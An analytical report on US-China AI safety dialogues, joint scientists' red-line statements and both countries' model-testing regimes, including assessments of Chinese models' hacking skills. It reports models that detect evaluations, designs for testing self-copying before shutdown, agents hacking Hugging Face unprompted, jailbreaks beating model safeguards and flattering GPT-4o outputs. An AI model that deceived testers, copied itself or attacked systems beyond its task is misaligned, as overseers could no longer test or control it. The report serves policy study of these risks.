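Little is public about how the sessions run. The best account is a short notice about the 12th round, held in Munich on 13 and 14 February 2025. In the session on terminology, the two sides proposed 20 terms related to AI risk, and each side then gave its own definitions of nine of them (Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025)). Hass said in Brookings' July 2026 podcast that some meetings seemed to achieve nothing, while others brought a sudden advance.

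The dialogue started with military questions, such as where to limit AI in national security and how to keep an accident from escalating into a conflict. Edelman said that Chinese and other counterparts had also raised AI-assisted bioterrorism by non-state actors as a real concern, though he doubted that Trump and Xi could discuss anything so sensitive. Xiao said that recent US-China track 2 talks have covered loss of control over AI systems, AI-enabled hacking, biological risks, terminology and confidence-building measures.

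The published work discusses testing mainly in relation to weapons. For example, the American experts say that humans have "meaningful" control over a weapon only if, among other things, its makers have designed and tested it so that trained operators can control it. Both teams also include a testing stage when they define an AI system's life cycle. But the American list has no entry for red-teaming or for safety evaluation of a general-purpose model.

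Some Chinese participants want to go further. Xiao has called for joint discussions on AI evaluation and safety testing. In May 2026 she also proposed joint or parallel scenario exercises, in which each team works through an imagined AI crisis, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Her colleague Sun Chenghao suggests breaking nuclear weapon systems and conflict scenarios into separate decision steps, so the two sides can find where AI adds risk. These proposals aren't evidence that the Brookings and Tsinghua teams have already run such an exercise or compared test methods.

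### Two glossaries, not one

The dialogue's best-known product is a pair of parallel glossaries. Each team wrote its own definitions, and neither agreed to the other's. People still often describe the glossaries as a joint text, and China Daily called them a "shared glossary" that gives experts a common framework. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) also warns that none of the American definitions is official. The American team added nine terms in March 2025 and one more in January 2026.

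Writing two lists was sensible because it lets readers see exactly where the experts differ. A single agreed text might have hidden those disagreements in vague wording.

One example is "loss of control", which the American experts define as a situation in which humans "are unable to direct or oversee an AI system". All the causes they give are properties of the system itself, including misalignment (when a system's goals differ from what people intended), deception, self-improvement and self-replication.

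The Chinese definition is in Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025). Li Qiang, a military law scholar, wrote it after finding no established definition in Chinese writing on AI. He considers control lost if a system fails to operate in line with the goals humans intended, or if humans cannot effectively oversee it and intervene. So far the two definitions overlap, although his first condition could also cover an ordinary malfunction.

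But Li then adds a category that the American definition lacks: loss of control over *knowledge* of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. He takes it from a Chinese governance framework. Suppose a terrorist asks a model for help with a biological weapon and the model helps. An American expert would call this misuse, because the model did what its user asked. Under the Chinese definition it is also a loss of control, because existing restrictions no longer contain the dangerous knowledge.

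Because of this difference, if two delegations agreed to exchange "loss-of-control evaluations", the Americans might bring tests of whether a model deceives its overseers or copies itself to another computer, while the Chinese might bring tests of how well a model answers questions about pathogens. The same confusion could affect the incident channel if officials used the phrase to decide when to send an alert.

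Translation also changed a commitment in Li's text. The English version says developers "will be required" to test regularly for loss-of-control risks. The Chinese version says developers test regularly, but it has no word for "required".

The term "AI safety" itself causes confusion, because the Chinese phrase for it, *rengong zhineng anquan*, also means AI security, the protection of AI systems from attack. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua fellow who has taken part in the dialogue, stressed the value of examining how each side defines and understands the key concepts. The glossaries achieve this modest aim.

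### Did the dialogue influence the nuclear statement?

The organisers also suggest a larger achievement, that an idea from the dialogue reached the two countries' leaders. Brookings' announcement of a public event, *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations between the United States and China*, lists among the dialogue's contributions "agreements to emphasize the importance of maintaining human control over nuclear decisionmaking". Biden and Xi made a very similar commitment in Lima in November 2024. Brookings also describes the dialogue as a place to explore new issues before governments have fully developed their positions.

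Some evidence supports this. The experts had been meeting for five years by the time of the Lima summit, and several of them knew officials well from their own time in government. One person interviewed for DefenseScoop (2024) said that without track 2 dialogues, AI "probably wouldn't have been" among the results of the Biden-Xi summit in November 2023, because the subject was so complicated that someone had to prepare officials for it. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), published by the ITU, a United Nations agency, similarly credits track 2 work with informing later official negotiations. But both claims are about track 2 in general, and neither traces the nuclear wording to the Brookings-Tsinghua talks.

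Other explanations are at least as good, including that officials worked out the agreement themselves. AI Safety in China, a newsletter from Concordia AI, credits the agreement to the official talks in Geneva in May 2024. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat who wrote about the dialogues in September 2026, mentions a working group on nuclear command and control that the two governments set up in 2024. Officials in such a group would have had the expertise and authority to draft the sentence.

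The idea was also not new to Beijing, which already held this view about ordinary weapons and hardly needed scholars to persuade it about nuclear ones. In Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), the Chinese team cites a working paper that China submitted to the United Nations in 2022, which accepted some autonomous weapons on condition that they always remain under human control.

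Hass called the Geneva meeting "shambolic" and said that the two governments arrived with different expectations of the agenda and of what they would achieve. This confusion suggests that nearly five years of track 2 meetings had not prepared officials well, which is awkward for the organisers. The experts may have given officials ideas but been unable to do the diplomatic preparation for them.

The dialogue probably helped make the idea familiar to people in both capitals, but nobody has shown that it caused the statement. Better evidence would be a dated memo from the dialogue with similar wording, or an official's account, from either government, of where the sentence came from.

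### The company meetings of 2023

The Brookings-Tsinghua teams consist mainly of security experts. A different group brought in companies that build frontier models. Scientists and policy experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere met experts from Tsinghua University and other Chinese state institutions in Geneva in July and October 2023, months before the two governments met there. Cohere is Canadian, though press reports called all three companies American.

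The public learned of the meetings in January 2024, when the Financial Times reported on them from unnamed sources. Most of what other outlets published comes from that report, which Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies* summarises fairly fully. Participants said they had discussed the technology's risks and encouraged investment in safety research, with the ultimate goal of finding a scientific way to develop more advanced AI safely. One said the organisers had briefed White House, British and Chinese officials beforehand. The governments did not take part in the talks.

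The Shaikh Group, a convening body, brought the two sides together, according to Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Technology Hegemony War US-China AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'*. Three of China's largest AI companies, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu, were absent. DailyAI reported that Google DeepMind received a briefing but did not participate.

The reports name no Chinese company that attended, so the headline of a "secret summit between US and Chinese companies" is misleading. This absence limited what the meetings could do for testing, because the OpenAI and Anthropic staff who tested their own models before release could not compare their work there with people doing the same job at ByteDance or Baidu. The reports also do not mention any exchange of test methods, questions or results. One source told the Financial Times that no international standards on safety and alignment would be possible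 without agreement among "this group of actors". That may be true, but the group would have to include the main Chinese developers.

### Concordia AI's count of a dozen

These two series are part of a larger set. Kimmel reports that Concordia AI counts 12 track 2 dialogues on AI between China and the West. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) puts the figure at "a dozen" discussions since 2023, including track 1.5. The number presumably refers to series of meetings, because the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue alone has had 14 rounds. It also covers Western countries in general, so some of the 12 may not involve Americans.

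Neither Kimmel nor Thorbecke lists the organisers or the subjects. The count may come from the 2026 edition of Concordia AI's annual report, which Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* says was released in July.

For an earlier edition, *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), Concordia AI built a database of track 1.5 and track 2 dialogues between China and Western countries and found eight that had focused on AI since 2022. Only two of the eight dealt mainly with the safety and governance of frontier models, and one of those was the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings among leading scientists. For comparison, the United States and China alone had at least 40 unofficial dialogues on all subjects.

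Concordia AI also found that most participants were experts in foreign policy or military affairs. Fewer were academic scientists or people from industry, and few specialized in biosecurity or cybersecurity. Such a group can discuss why testing matters but would struggle to judge whether a particular test is any good.

The rise from eight to 12 suggests growth, but the two counts start from different years and may use different criteria. Organisers of other recent talks include the Asia Society, whose track 1.5 series began in 2023, and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment (2026), who convenes track 2 dialogues between American and Chinese AI experts. It is unclear whether Concordia AI counts all of these.

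Concordia AI's published figures also do not show how many dialogues dealt with evaluation or red-teaming. In 2024 the two on frontier safety were the most likely to have done so. Interest has grown since. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University listed model-evaluation methods and red-teaming among the things the two countries could exchange, provided the exchange was mutual. At a Brookings event in October 2026, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested technical exchanges on how to test models that may behave differently once they recognise a test (China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026)). These public suggestions do not show that the two sides have discussed the topics in private.

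People who attend these dialogues may also be too hopeful about what governments will do with them. Kimmel asked seven former US officials who had dealt with China and six people who worked on track 2 dialogues or AI safety to rate 12 possible topics for official talks. Both groups thought the topics valuable, but the former officials gave only two of them, nuclear risk and the use of new models to repair weaknesses in open-source software, a better than even chance of a productive dialogue. The track 2 group was more optimistic about nearly every topic. The poll is weak evidence because it included only 13 people, most of them Kimmel's contacts, but it fits a common complaint that unofficial experts underestimate the politics. A September 2026 commentary from Tsinghua CISS partly supports that complaint, saying that experts already discuss many of the technical questions in track 2 meetings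 and that the main obstacle now is political.

### How confidentiality affects the record

Many such meetings follow the Chatham House rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but may not reveal who said it or who else was there. Some organisers also keep the participant list secret, which makes it easier for some people to attend but can make the dialogue less credible to outsiders. Guest and colleagues suggest announcing only some of the names as a compromise.

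Under these rules, organisers tend to publish what both sides are happy to see in print, such as a glossary or a list of shared concerns. They have little reason to describe a failed session, and a participant who changed her mind about a test because of something a rival told her may be unable to say so. The public record therefore leaves out many failures and some of the most useful exchanges.

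The organisers are also the main source of evidence for the dialogues' success. They need money for the next round and access to officials, so they have reason to believe that their work matters. Officials who borrowed an idea may prefer not to admit it, particularly if it came from a meeting with a rival country's experts. This makes claims of influence equally hard to confirm or disprove.

The same caution applies to the lack of public evidence on testing. The 2023 company meetings stayed out of the press for months, and participants could have compared red-teaming methods there without anyone reporting it. But Guest and colleagues advise organisers to discourage participants from discussing technical details, because this could help a rival build stronger models. If organisers followed that advice, participants probably rarely discussed test methods in detail.

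Organisers could publish more without breaking confidence. The notice about the Munich round gives the number of terms the teams proposed and defined, without naming any speaker. A similar notice about testing could list the kinds of evaluation the two sides compared and where their methods differed.

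## Scientists' meetings and the statements they signed

Since October 2023, scientists from China, North America and Europe have held five private meetings, known as the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), and have published a joint statement each time. The four founders of the series are Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a Tsinghua professor and former president of Baidu. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing.

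### Ditchley, October 2023

The first meeting took place at Ditchley Park near Oxford, shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Nineteen people signed the statement, which appears in English and Chinese in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). Most signatories were academics, and none worked for OpenAI, Google or a large Chinese technology company.

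The scientists asked governments to make developers register any model above a capability threshold, including open-source copies, and to require independent audits of model safety and information security. Developers would also have to tell the authorities in advance how they expected their systems to behave in outside tests. Badly wrong predictions would show that a developer didn't understand its own model.

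The signatories also called for "red lines", limits that an AI system must never cross. If a system crossed one, its operators would have to shut down the system and every copy of it immediately. Developers would have to convince regulators beforehand that their systems wouldn't cross these lines. The statement did not list any red lines, and the shutdown rule suits closed models much better than open-weight ones.

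The two language versions differ slightly. In English, the signatories believe AI "may" pose an existential risk in the coming decades, while in Chinese they believe it will. The Chinese version also adds that developers must satisfy regulators to get approval, which sounds more like a licence.

### Beijing, March 2024

The second meeting produced the list. The new signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, and Fu Ying, who had led the Chinese side of the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue. Zhang Peng, chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, also signed, but no employee of a leading American developer did.

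In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), they proposed five red lines. In paraphrase, no AI system should:

- be able to make copies of itself, or make itself more capable, unless people have expressly agreed and helped;
- act to increase its own power and influence unduly;
- substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions;
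- be able to carry out, by itself, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm;
- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other lines.

The last one protects the tests for the other four, because a model that can fool its testers will pass all of them.

The signatories wanted developers to have to show that their systems would not cross a line, for instance through rigorous tests or mathematical proofs. They also wanted more red-teaming and more automated evaluation under human oversight. A country would have access to global markets only if an international audit found that its rules met a common standard. Neither Washington nor Beijing has accepted anything close to this.

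On the second day, the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the developer 01.AI, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. The officials "expressed enthusiasm", but this is the organisers' account, and expressing enthusiasm did not commit the officials to anything.

### Venice, September 2024

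The Beijing list didn't explain how to tell when a model was getting close to a red line. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposed early-warning thresholds, which are levels of capability that a model would reach before it crossed a red line. A model below these thresholds would need only limited testing, but the developer of a model above them would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument that the design is safe. Governments could require independent experts to approve the safety case before any further training or release.

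The signatories wanted a safety case because they doubted that testing was enough. They wrote that testing gives only a "coarse-grained understanding" of a model. They also wanted monitoring after release, since a model may behave differently once it interacts with many users and other AI systems.

The Venice meeting went furthest on verification. The scientists called for research into methods that would let a government check a developer's claims about safety and, later, another government's. These might include independent audits, software records and mechanisms built into AI chips. Without such methods, officials in either country who hear that a model from the other has passed a test have to take it on trust.

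For the first time, staff of leading developers in both countries signed: Sam Bowman of Anthropic and Tang Jie of Zhipu AI.

### Shanghai, July 2025

The fourth meeting dealt with AI deception. The signatories wrote that some systems already showed "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) points out that earlier statements had placed such risks largely in the future.

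According to IDAIS, the scientists asked governments to require safety evaluations, red-teaming and monitoring before and after release. They also called for red lines that other countries could verify, an international body to coordinate standards, and research into systems that are safe by design. The emphasis had shifted from a system's abilities, which testers can measure before release, to actions it must never take, which require monitoring for as long as the system is running.

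Bowman signed again, as did Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the Chinese developer StepFun. Wei Kai of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-affiliated institute that evaluates AI models and helps write standards, also signed. On 24 July, during the dialogue, Hinton met Chen Jining, the Communist Party secretary of Shanghai (Shanghai Municipal Government, *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC*, 2025). Chen is a very senior official, one of the 24 members of the Politburo. The official readout does not mention which AI risks they discussed.

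### London, April 2026

The fifth meeting, at the Royal Society in London, turned from AI escaping human control to criminals and terrorists using existing models. The full text of its statement is in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). The signatories expected that within a year non-state actors with minimal capacity would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities, and thought biological misuse would follow soon after. They said the United States and China had a particular responsibility for coordination.

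The statement is more practical about testing than the earlier ones. The signatories proposed that each leading AI country build its own capacity to evaluate frontier models for cyberattack skills and for biological uplift, meaning how much better a person does at a harmful task with a model's help. Governments and developers would agree on levels of hacking ability that trigger testing before release and, if necessary, a delay. They would put this into a "legal compact" rather than rely on voluntary promises alone. The signatories also wanted countries to share signs of AI-enabled cyberattacks but didn't ask them to pool their tests.

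The London statement does not use the words "red line". A threshold that triggers a delay is probably easier for a government to accept than an absolute ban.

The English and Chinese versions differ here too. In the English, states should "commit to prevention efforts", which a government could do alone, whereas in the Chinese they should commit to working together to prevent the threats.

### Turning a red line into a test

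The first Beijing red line, on self-copying, sounds clear enough, but a tester would need four things to apply it.

One of the red lines, which bars a model from copying itself without "explicit human approval", describes behaviour that testers can measure. They could put a model in charge of two computers on a sealed network, the first holding the model's weights and the software that runs it, and the second empty. The model has copied itself if, without human help, it sets up a working version on the second computer that answers a set of questions as the original does. If the testers tell the model to copy itself, however, they have arguably given that approval, so they learn only whether it can. To find out whether it would do so unasked, they could give it a routine maintenance job and let it discover a notice that the first computer will be switched off that evening.

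They must also decide whether the model starts with access to its own weights. A closed model would have to steal them from its developer's servers, while an open-weight model could download them from a public website.

The next step is to set a threshold. Read literally, "able to" means that one success in any number of attempts is enough. A regulator might instead tolerate a success rate of up to 1%. Testers would then need about 300 failed attempts in a row to show that the rate is within that limit, as with the algebra tutor. An early-warning threshold could be lower, such as completing half of the steps.

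A developer testing its own model has the best access to it but also the strongest reason to find no problems. An outside institute would need similar access, and a foreign government would need some reason to believe the institute's results.

Finally, crossing the line must have a consequence, because otherwise the test only produces a score. The scientists proposed a shutdown at Ditchley, and at Venice they suggested that independent experts might have to approve further training.

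By 2026 researchers had made progress in defining the behaviour and the threshold for a red line. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's 2025 framework sets out red lines and early-warning indicators for self-replication and several other dangers, and the laboratory evaluated 18 models against them. But the laboratory did its own testing, and the framework is a guideline that cannot force other developers to stop. In the ITU's 2025 report, Zhang Ya-Qin, who had signed the Beijing statement, was still calling for investment in research to define red lines.

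The Beijing statement drew a red line at cyberattacks that cause "serious" losses, but it gave no figure for "serious" and came with no agreed consequence for crossing the line. In London, the signatories wrote that frontier systems could find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and browser. Three months later, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face on their own. Whether that crossed the red line depends on how much damage they did.

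### The International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus

Scientists from rival countries find it easier to agree on priorities if they start from the same evidence. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, the governments present agreed to support an independent report on frontier AI's capabilities and risks, and Britain commissioned Bengio to lead it (UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023)). The United States and China both signed the summit's declaration. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin are among the advisers to the resulting International AI Safety Report. The 2026 edition makes no specific policy recommendations, according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, so officials in either country can accept its findings without committing to a policy.

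The Singapore Consensus is a research agenda that accompanies that report. Its first edition came out of an April 2025 conference in Singapore, which aimed to identify and rank the areas of technical safety research that are widely considered valuable (Singapore Conference on AI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025)). The first edition grouped these areas into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. The second edition added societal resilience, because there had been enough incidents to show that prevention alone wasn't working.

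*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes how the participants reached agreement. The writers drafted a text from the International AI Safety Report and other research agendas, sent it to a 14-member steering committee and everyone attending, and revised it several times. More than 100 people from 13 countries met to discuss it in May 2026. Five of the committee members worked at Chinese institutions. This process tends to remove whatever some participants strongly oppose, and the organisers had ruled policy out of scope from the start. It is also much easier to agree that a problem deserves research than to agree to stop a release.

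The contributors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, and of Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Ant Group, a much better mix of developers than at the 2023 company meetings in Geneva. The British, Japanese and South Korean AI safety institutes also contributed, as did CAICT. Nobody from CAISI, the American testing body, is listed.

#### Risk assessment

According to the chapter on risk assessment, current tests can prove little, because a model could behave worse than anything testers find. In one large competition, participants found more than 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 AI systems already in use. OpenAI's evaluations failed to catch that a 2025 version of its GPT-4o model flattered users so much that it affirmed unhealthy behaviour.

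Models can also detect when they are being tested. When the testing company Apollo Research examined Anthropic's Claude 4.6, the model's output often included remarks that it was probably being evaluated. These were so frequent that Apollo concluded its tests could not give reliable evidence of the model's real alignment. This is a problem for any red line that depends on a test result. Suggested remedies include removing the clues that give a test away and watching for suspicious behaviour while it runs.

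Other recommendations would help foreign colleagues directly. Casper and colleagues want testers to record the system's version, the task, how they elicited answers, the criteria for success, and the assumptions that connect a score to a real danger. They also want safety benchmarks in many languages. They describe a "double-blind" arrangement in which the outside tester cannot see the model's weights and the developer cannot see which tests are run. Researchers know that such secure systems are possible, but hardly any are in use.

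They cite several experiments on self-copying and resistance to shutdown. They interpret the results as early evidence about particular abilities, not as a demonstration that current systems could escape human control altogether. Defining clear red lines that testers can apply is still one of their priorities.

#### Why competitors might share

Their case for sharing rests on self-interest. A misused or faulty model can do harm anywhere, and a few well-known accidents could make people everywhere wary of AI, including customers of companies that had done nothing wrong. Much safety work also gives its owner little commercial advantage. Boeing and Airbus compete for orders but cooperate on safety information and standards. In AI, candidates for sharing include carefully defined risk thresholds, some kinds of evaluation and methods of verification.

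The comparison with aircraft makers is only partly convincing. Boeing and Airbus answer to regulators that can ground a plane, which gives both companies a reason to agree on what "safe" means. AI developers face nothing comparable across borders. An accident may also drive customers to a rival rather than away from AI. The argument is stronger for governments, which have to deal with the harm no matter who made the model. Even so, the contributors exclude sensitive intellectual property, and it is hard to decide which research is safe to share.

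### Whom the signatories speak for

None of these people can commit a government or a company. Participants contributed to the Singapore Consensus as individuals. Zhang Peng's signature on the Beijing statement did not oblige Zhipu AI to test for anything, and Bowman's did not bind Anthropic. Fu Ying had already left the foreign ministry. Well-known scientists may also attract more attention than their influence at home warrants.

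The objection about authority is right, but some signatories help write policy in their jobs. The Carnegie Endowment traces CnAISDA to a small group of Chinese scientists who began worrying about AI safety in the late 2010s. Prominent Chinese participation in international forums, including the Bletchley summit, helped make AI safety a legitimate concern for policymakers, though they ranked it below economic growth. An internationally connected group within China then built CnAISDA. Carnegie doesn't include IDAIS in its examples of these forums, but many of the same people were involved in both.

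This kind of influence is slow and limited. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* finds that CnAISDA faces obstacles in turning its expertise into influence. The American signatories, mostly professors, have no similar institution to work through, and their government's testing body did not attend the Singapore meeting.

### Traces in official and company policy

The clearest sign of IDAIS's influence is the Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework, which combines the red lines from the Beijing statement with the early warnings from the Venice statement. Two of the laboratory's scientists had signed the Venice statement. But IDAIS was probably one influence among several, because the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, had already proposed yellow and red lines in July 2024, before the Venice meeting, and the Venice signatories were themselves building on the safety policies of Western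 companies.

Zhipu AI joined the company safety pledges at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, two months after Zhang Peng signed the statement in Beijing. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) reports that China did not join the governments' statement at Seoul. In July 2025, the day after the Shanghai dialogue ended, CAICT and other institutions released an updated set of voluntary commitments for Chinese companies. The update added promises to guard against frontier risks and to exchange best practices internationally. The dialogue is very unlikely to have inspired the update, since the two texts came only a day apart, but CAICT staff were involved in both.

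Several official measures resemble IDAIS proposals, but there is no documented link between them. China's Global AI Governance Action Plan, which also appeared at that week's conference, calls for shared platforms and mutually recognised safety tests. The Venice signatories had asked for mutual recognition ten months earlier. They had also wanted governments to report incidents to each other, and Washington and Beijing agreed on an incident channel in 2026. Bessent's plan to keep powerful models from non-state actors came a month after the London statement, but Mythos is a more likely cause. The American executive order of June 2026 encourages testing before release, but the London signatories wanted it to be mandatory.

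Other ideas were already in Chinese policy. China had an algorithm registry before the Ditchley signatories asked for registration, though it was not based on the capability of frontier models. In the month of the Ditchley meeting, China's foreign ministry supported discussions at the United Nations on an international institution to govern AI, according to a statement quoted in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California.

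The most demanding clauses have had no visible effect on either government's policy. At Ditchley and in Beijing, the scientists asked developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. By Venice they were asking for research funds that would grow to "a significant fraction" of global spending, and the London statement gives no figure. The Chinese company commitments do not include the proposed shutdown of every copy of a dangerous system. Kratsios's rejection of global governance leaves little room for the proposal to make market access depend on an international audit.

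## How the two countries test AI models, and what they have found in each other's

The United States and China developed separate ways of testing AI models while their scientists were signing joint statements. In the United States, testing before release is voluntary and concentrates on threats to national security, especially hacking. In China, companies must test public chatbots before launch, but mainly for content the government forbids. The United States therefore has more practice than China at measuring dangerous abilities, but less at making every company take a test.

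### American testing

CAISI's agreements with five American developers give its testers access that the public doesn't have. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), for example, compares a Chinese model with versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models that ran without system-level safeguards, such as filters on requests and replies.

CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which matches Trump's preferred term for AI. According to the CAISSI page from NIST, the standards agency that houses it, the centre leads unclassified evaluations and concentrates on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also evaluates "adversary" systems and looks for hidden back doors in them.

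The June 2026 executive order added a classified process, which the national security agencies lead in coordination with CAISI. They use a secret benchmark to decide whether a model's hacking skills make it a "covered frontier model". The order's voluntary 30-day access applies only to such models. Asia Society attributes the secrecy to concern that a published threshold could reveal something about American cyber operations. American officials could hardly show the benchmark to their Chinese counterparts for the same reason.

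Critics of the order also complain that the government has cut staff at the agencies that would do the testing, according to the news site Domino Theory. Another complaint is that the process covers only closed models, which leaves out Chinese open-weight ones. CAISI tests the strongest Chinese models anyway, so this gap is less serious than it sounds, but it usually tests them only after anyone can download them.

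The Energy Department has done classified testing the longest. Since April 2024, its nuclear security agency and the national laboratories have examined Anthropic's models in a Top Secret environment to see whether they could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. The agency and Anthropic also developed filters for nuclear questions and are sharing the method with other developers through an industry body.

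Beyond these government tests, American developers set most of their own rules. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the written safety policies of 12 companies, most of them American and none Chinese. It used 65 criteria, taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, the Canadian company Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice among the 12 on every criterion would have scored 54%.

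The weakest parts are the ones a foreign government would most want to know about. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and most used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development. Stelling and colleagues scored what companies promised rather than what they did, so a careful company with a vague policy would score badly. Some of these promises now have legal force, because a California law, SB-53, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it. It is still unclear what counts as a violation.

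### Chinese testing

Under rules from 2023, providers must submit their models to the Cyberspace Administration of China for content security tests before public release. Asia Society describes this filing system as the main way in which Beijing clears generative AI services. China's cybersecurity standards committee, known as TC260, set out the details in 2024 and later turned them into a national standard. A company, or an outside tester it hires, has to draw three samples of questions:

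- at least 1,000 from a bank that covers 31 kinds of harm, including political content and discrimination, with acceptable answers to at least 90%;
- at least 300 that the model should refuse, with refusals of at least 95%;
- at least 300 ordinary ones, with refusals of no more than 5%.

The last two samples work like the safeguard test for the school's algebra tutor. The thresholds are reasonable for moderating content, where one bad answer does limited damage, but they would be much too loose for weapons. If a model answers 5% of forbidden requests, and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 20 times has about a 64% chance of getting at least one answer.

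The test applies to services for the public in China, so a developer doesn't need to pass it to publish a model's weights for users abroad. Those releases concern Americans most.

China's official guidance on more extreme dangers is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 and the national computer emergency team issued in September 2024 and updated a year later. The second version discusses loss of control and misuse for cyberattacks and CBRN weapons, and introduces a system for grading risks. Asia Society calls it the closest thing China has to an official list of frontier risks and suggests that the two governments use it as a reference. But the framework is guidance, so it doesn't require developers to pass a frontier-risk test before releasing a model.

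In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu AI, signed the Chinese industry's first AI safety commitments. These are voluntary and include a promise to red-team their models. As with most American company policies, nobody outside the companies enforces them.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI went further in their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework of July 2025, because they connected test results to decisions. They call the early warnings "yellow lines". These and the red lines divide models into three zones:

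| Zone | Position | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Below the yellow line | Release the model normally and keep monitoring it |
| Yellow | Between the two lines | Strengthen safeguards and control who can use the model |
| Red | Past the red line | Suspend development, release or both |

To assign a model to a zone, testers consider what it can do, who might misuse it and where people will use it, so the same hacking skill could be acceptable in a model kept in a sealed laboratory but not in one the public can download. The framework's lines describe dangers in words. Testers have to choose the tests and decide which scores count as reaching a line, so two teams could follow the framework faithfully and put the same model in different zones.

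### What CAISI found in Chinese models

CAISI's newest assessment, published on 17 September 2026, found that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), its developer, Zhipu AI, which calls itself Z.ai abroad, had already warned that the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and had held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls.

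The delay doesn't seem to have fixed the problem. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. They published the paper for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Z.ai, so the comparison needs an independent check.

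#### Kimi K3

In July CAISI and its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. They published their results a week after the model's launch and shortly before the planned release of its weights. They ran only a selection of cyber tests because of how the model was hosted.

One test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2, the best earlier open-weight model, scored 24%. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, at which an attacker can run any code on the target. The strongest models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

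For the other main test, the institutes built a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 to step 11, and the most capable American models to step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models finished it in six and seven.

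That single success matters more for safety than the average, because a criminal who can run the model many times needs to succeed only once. However, the simulated network had no defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result applies only to small, weakly protected systems. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

#### GLM-5.2

CAISI's report on GLM-5.2, dated 8 July, gives the fullest description of how its staff test models. They downloaded the weights and ran the model on their own servers with the settings Z.ai recommends. They used Z.ai's own prompt for the mathematics tests, which raised the scores by 5 to 10%. To check their setup, they first reproduced two results that Z.ai had published.

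In tests, GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older. It was as good at hacking as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 80%. The two models scored nearly the same on the mathematics tests.

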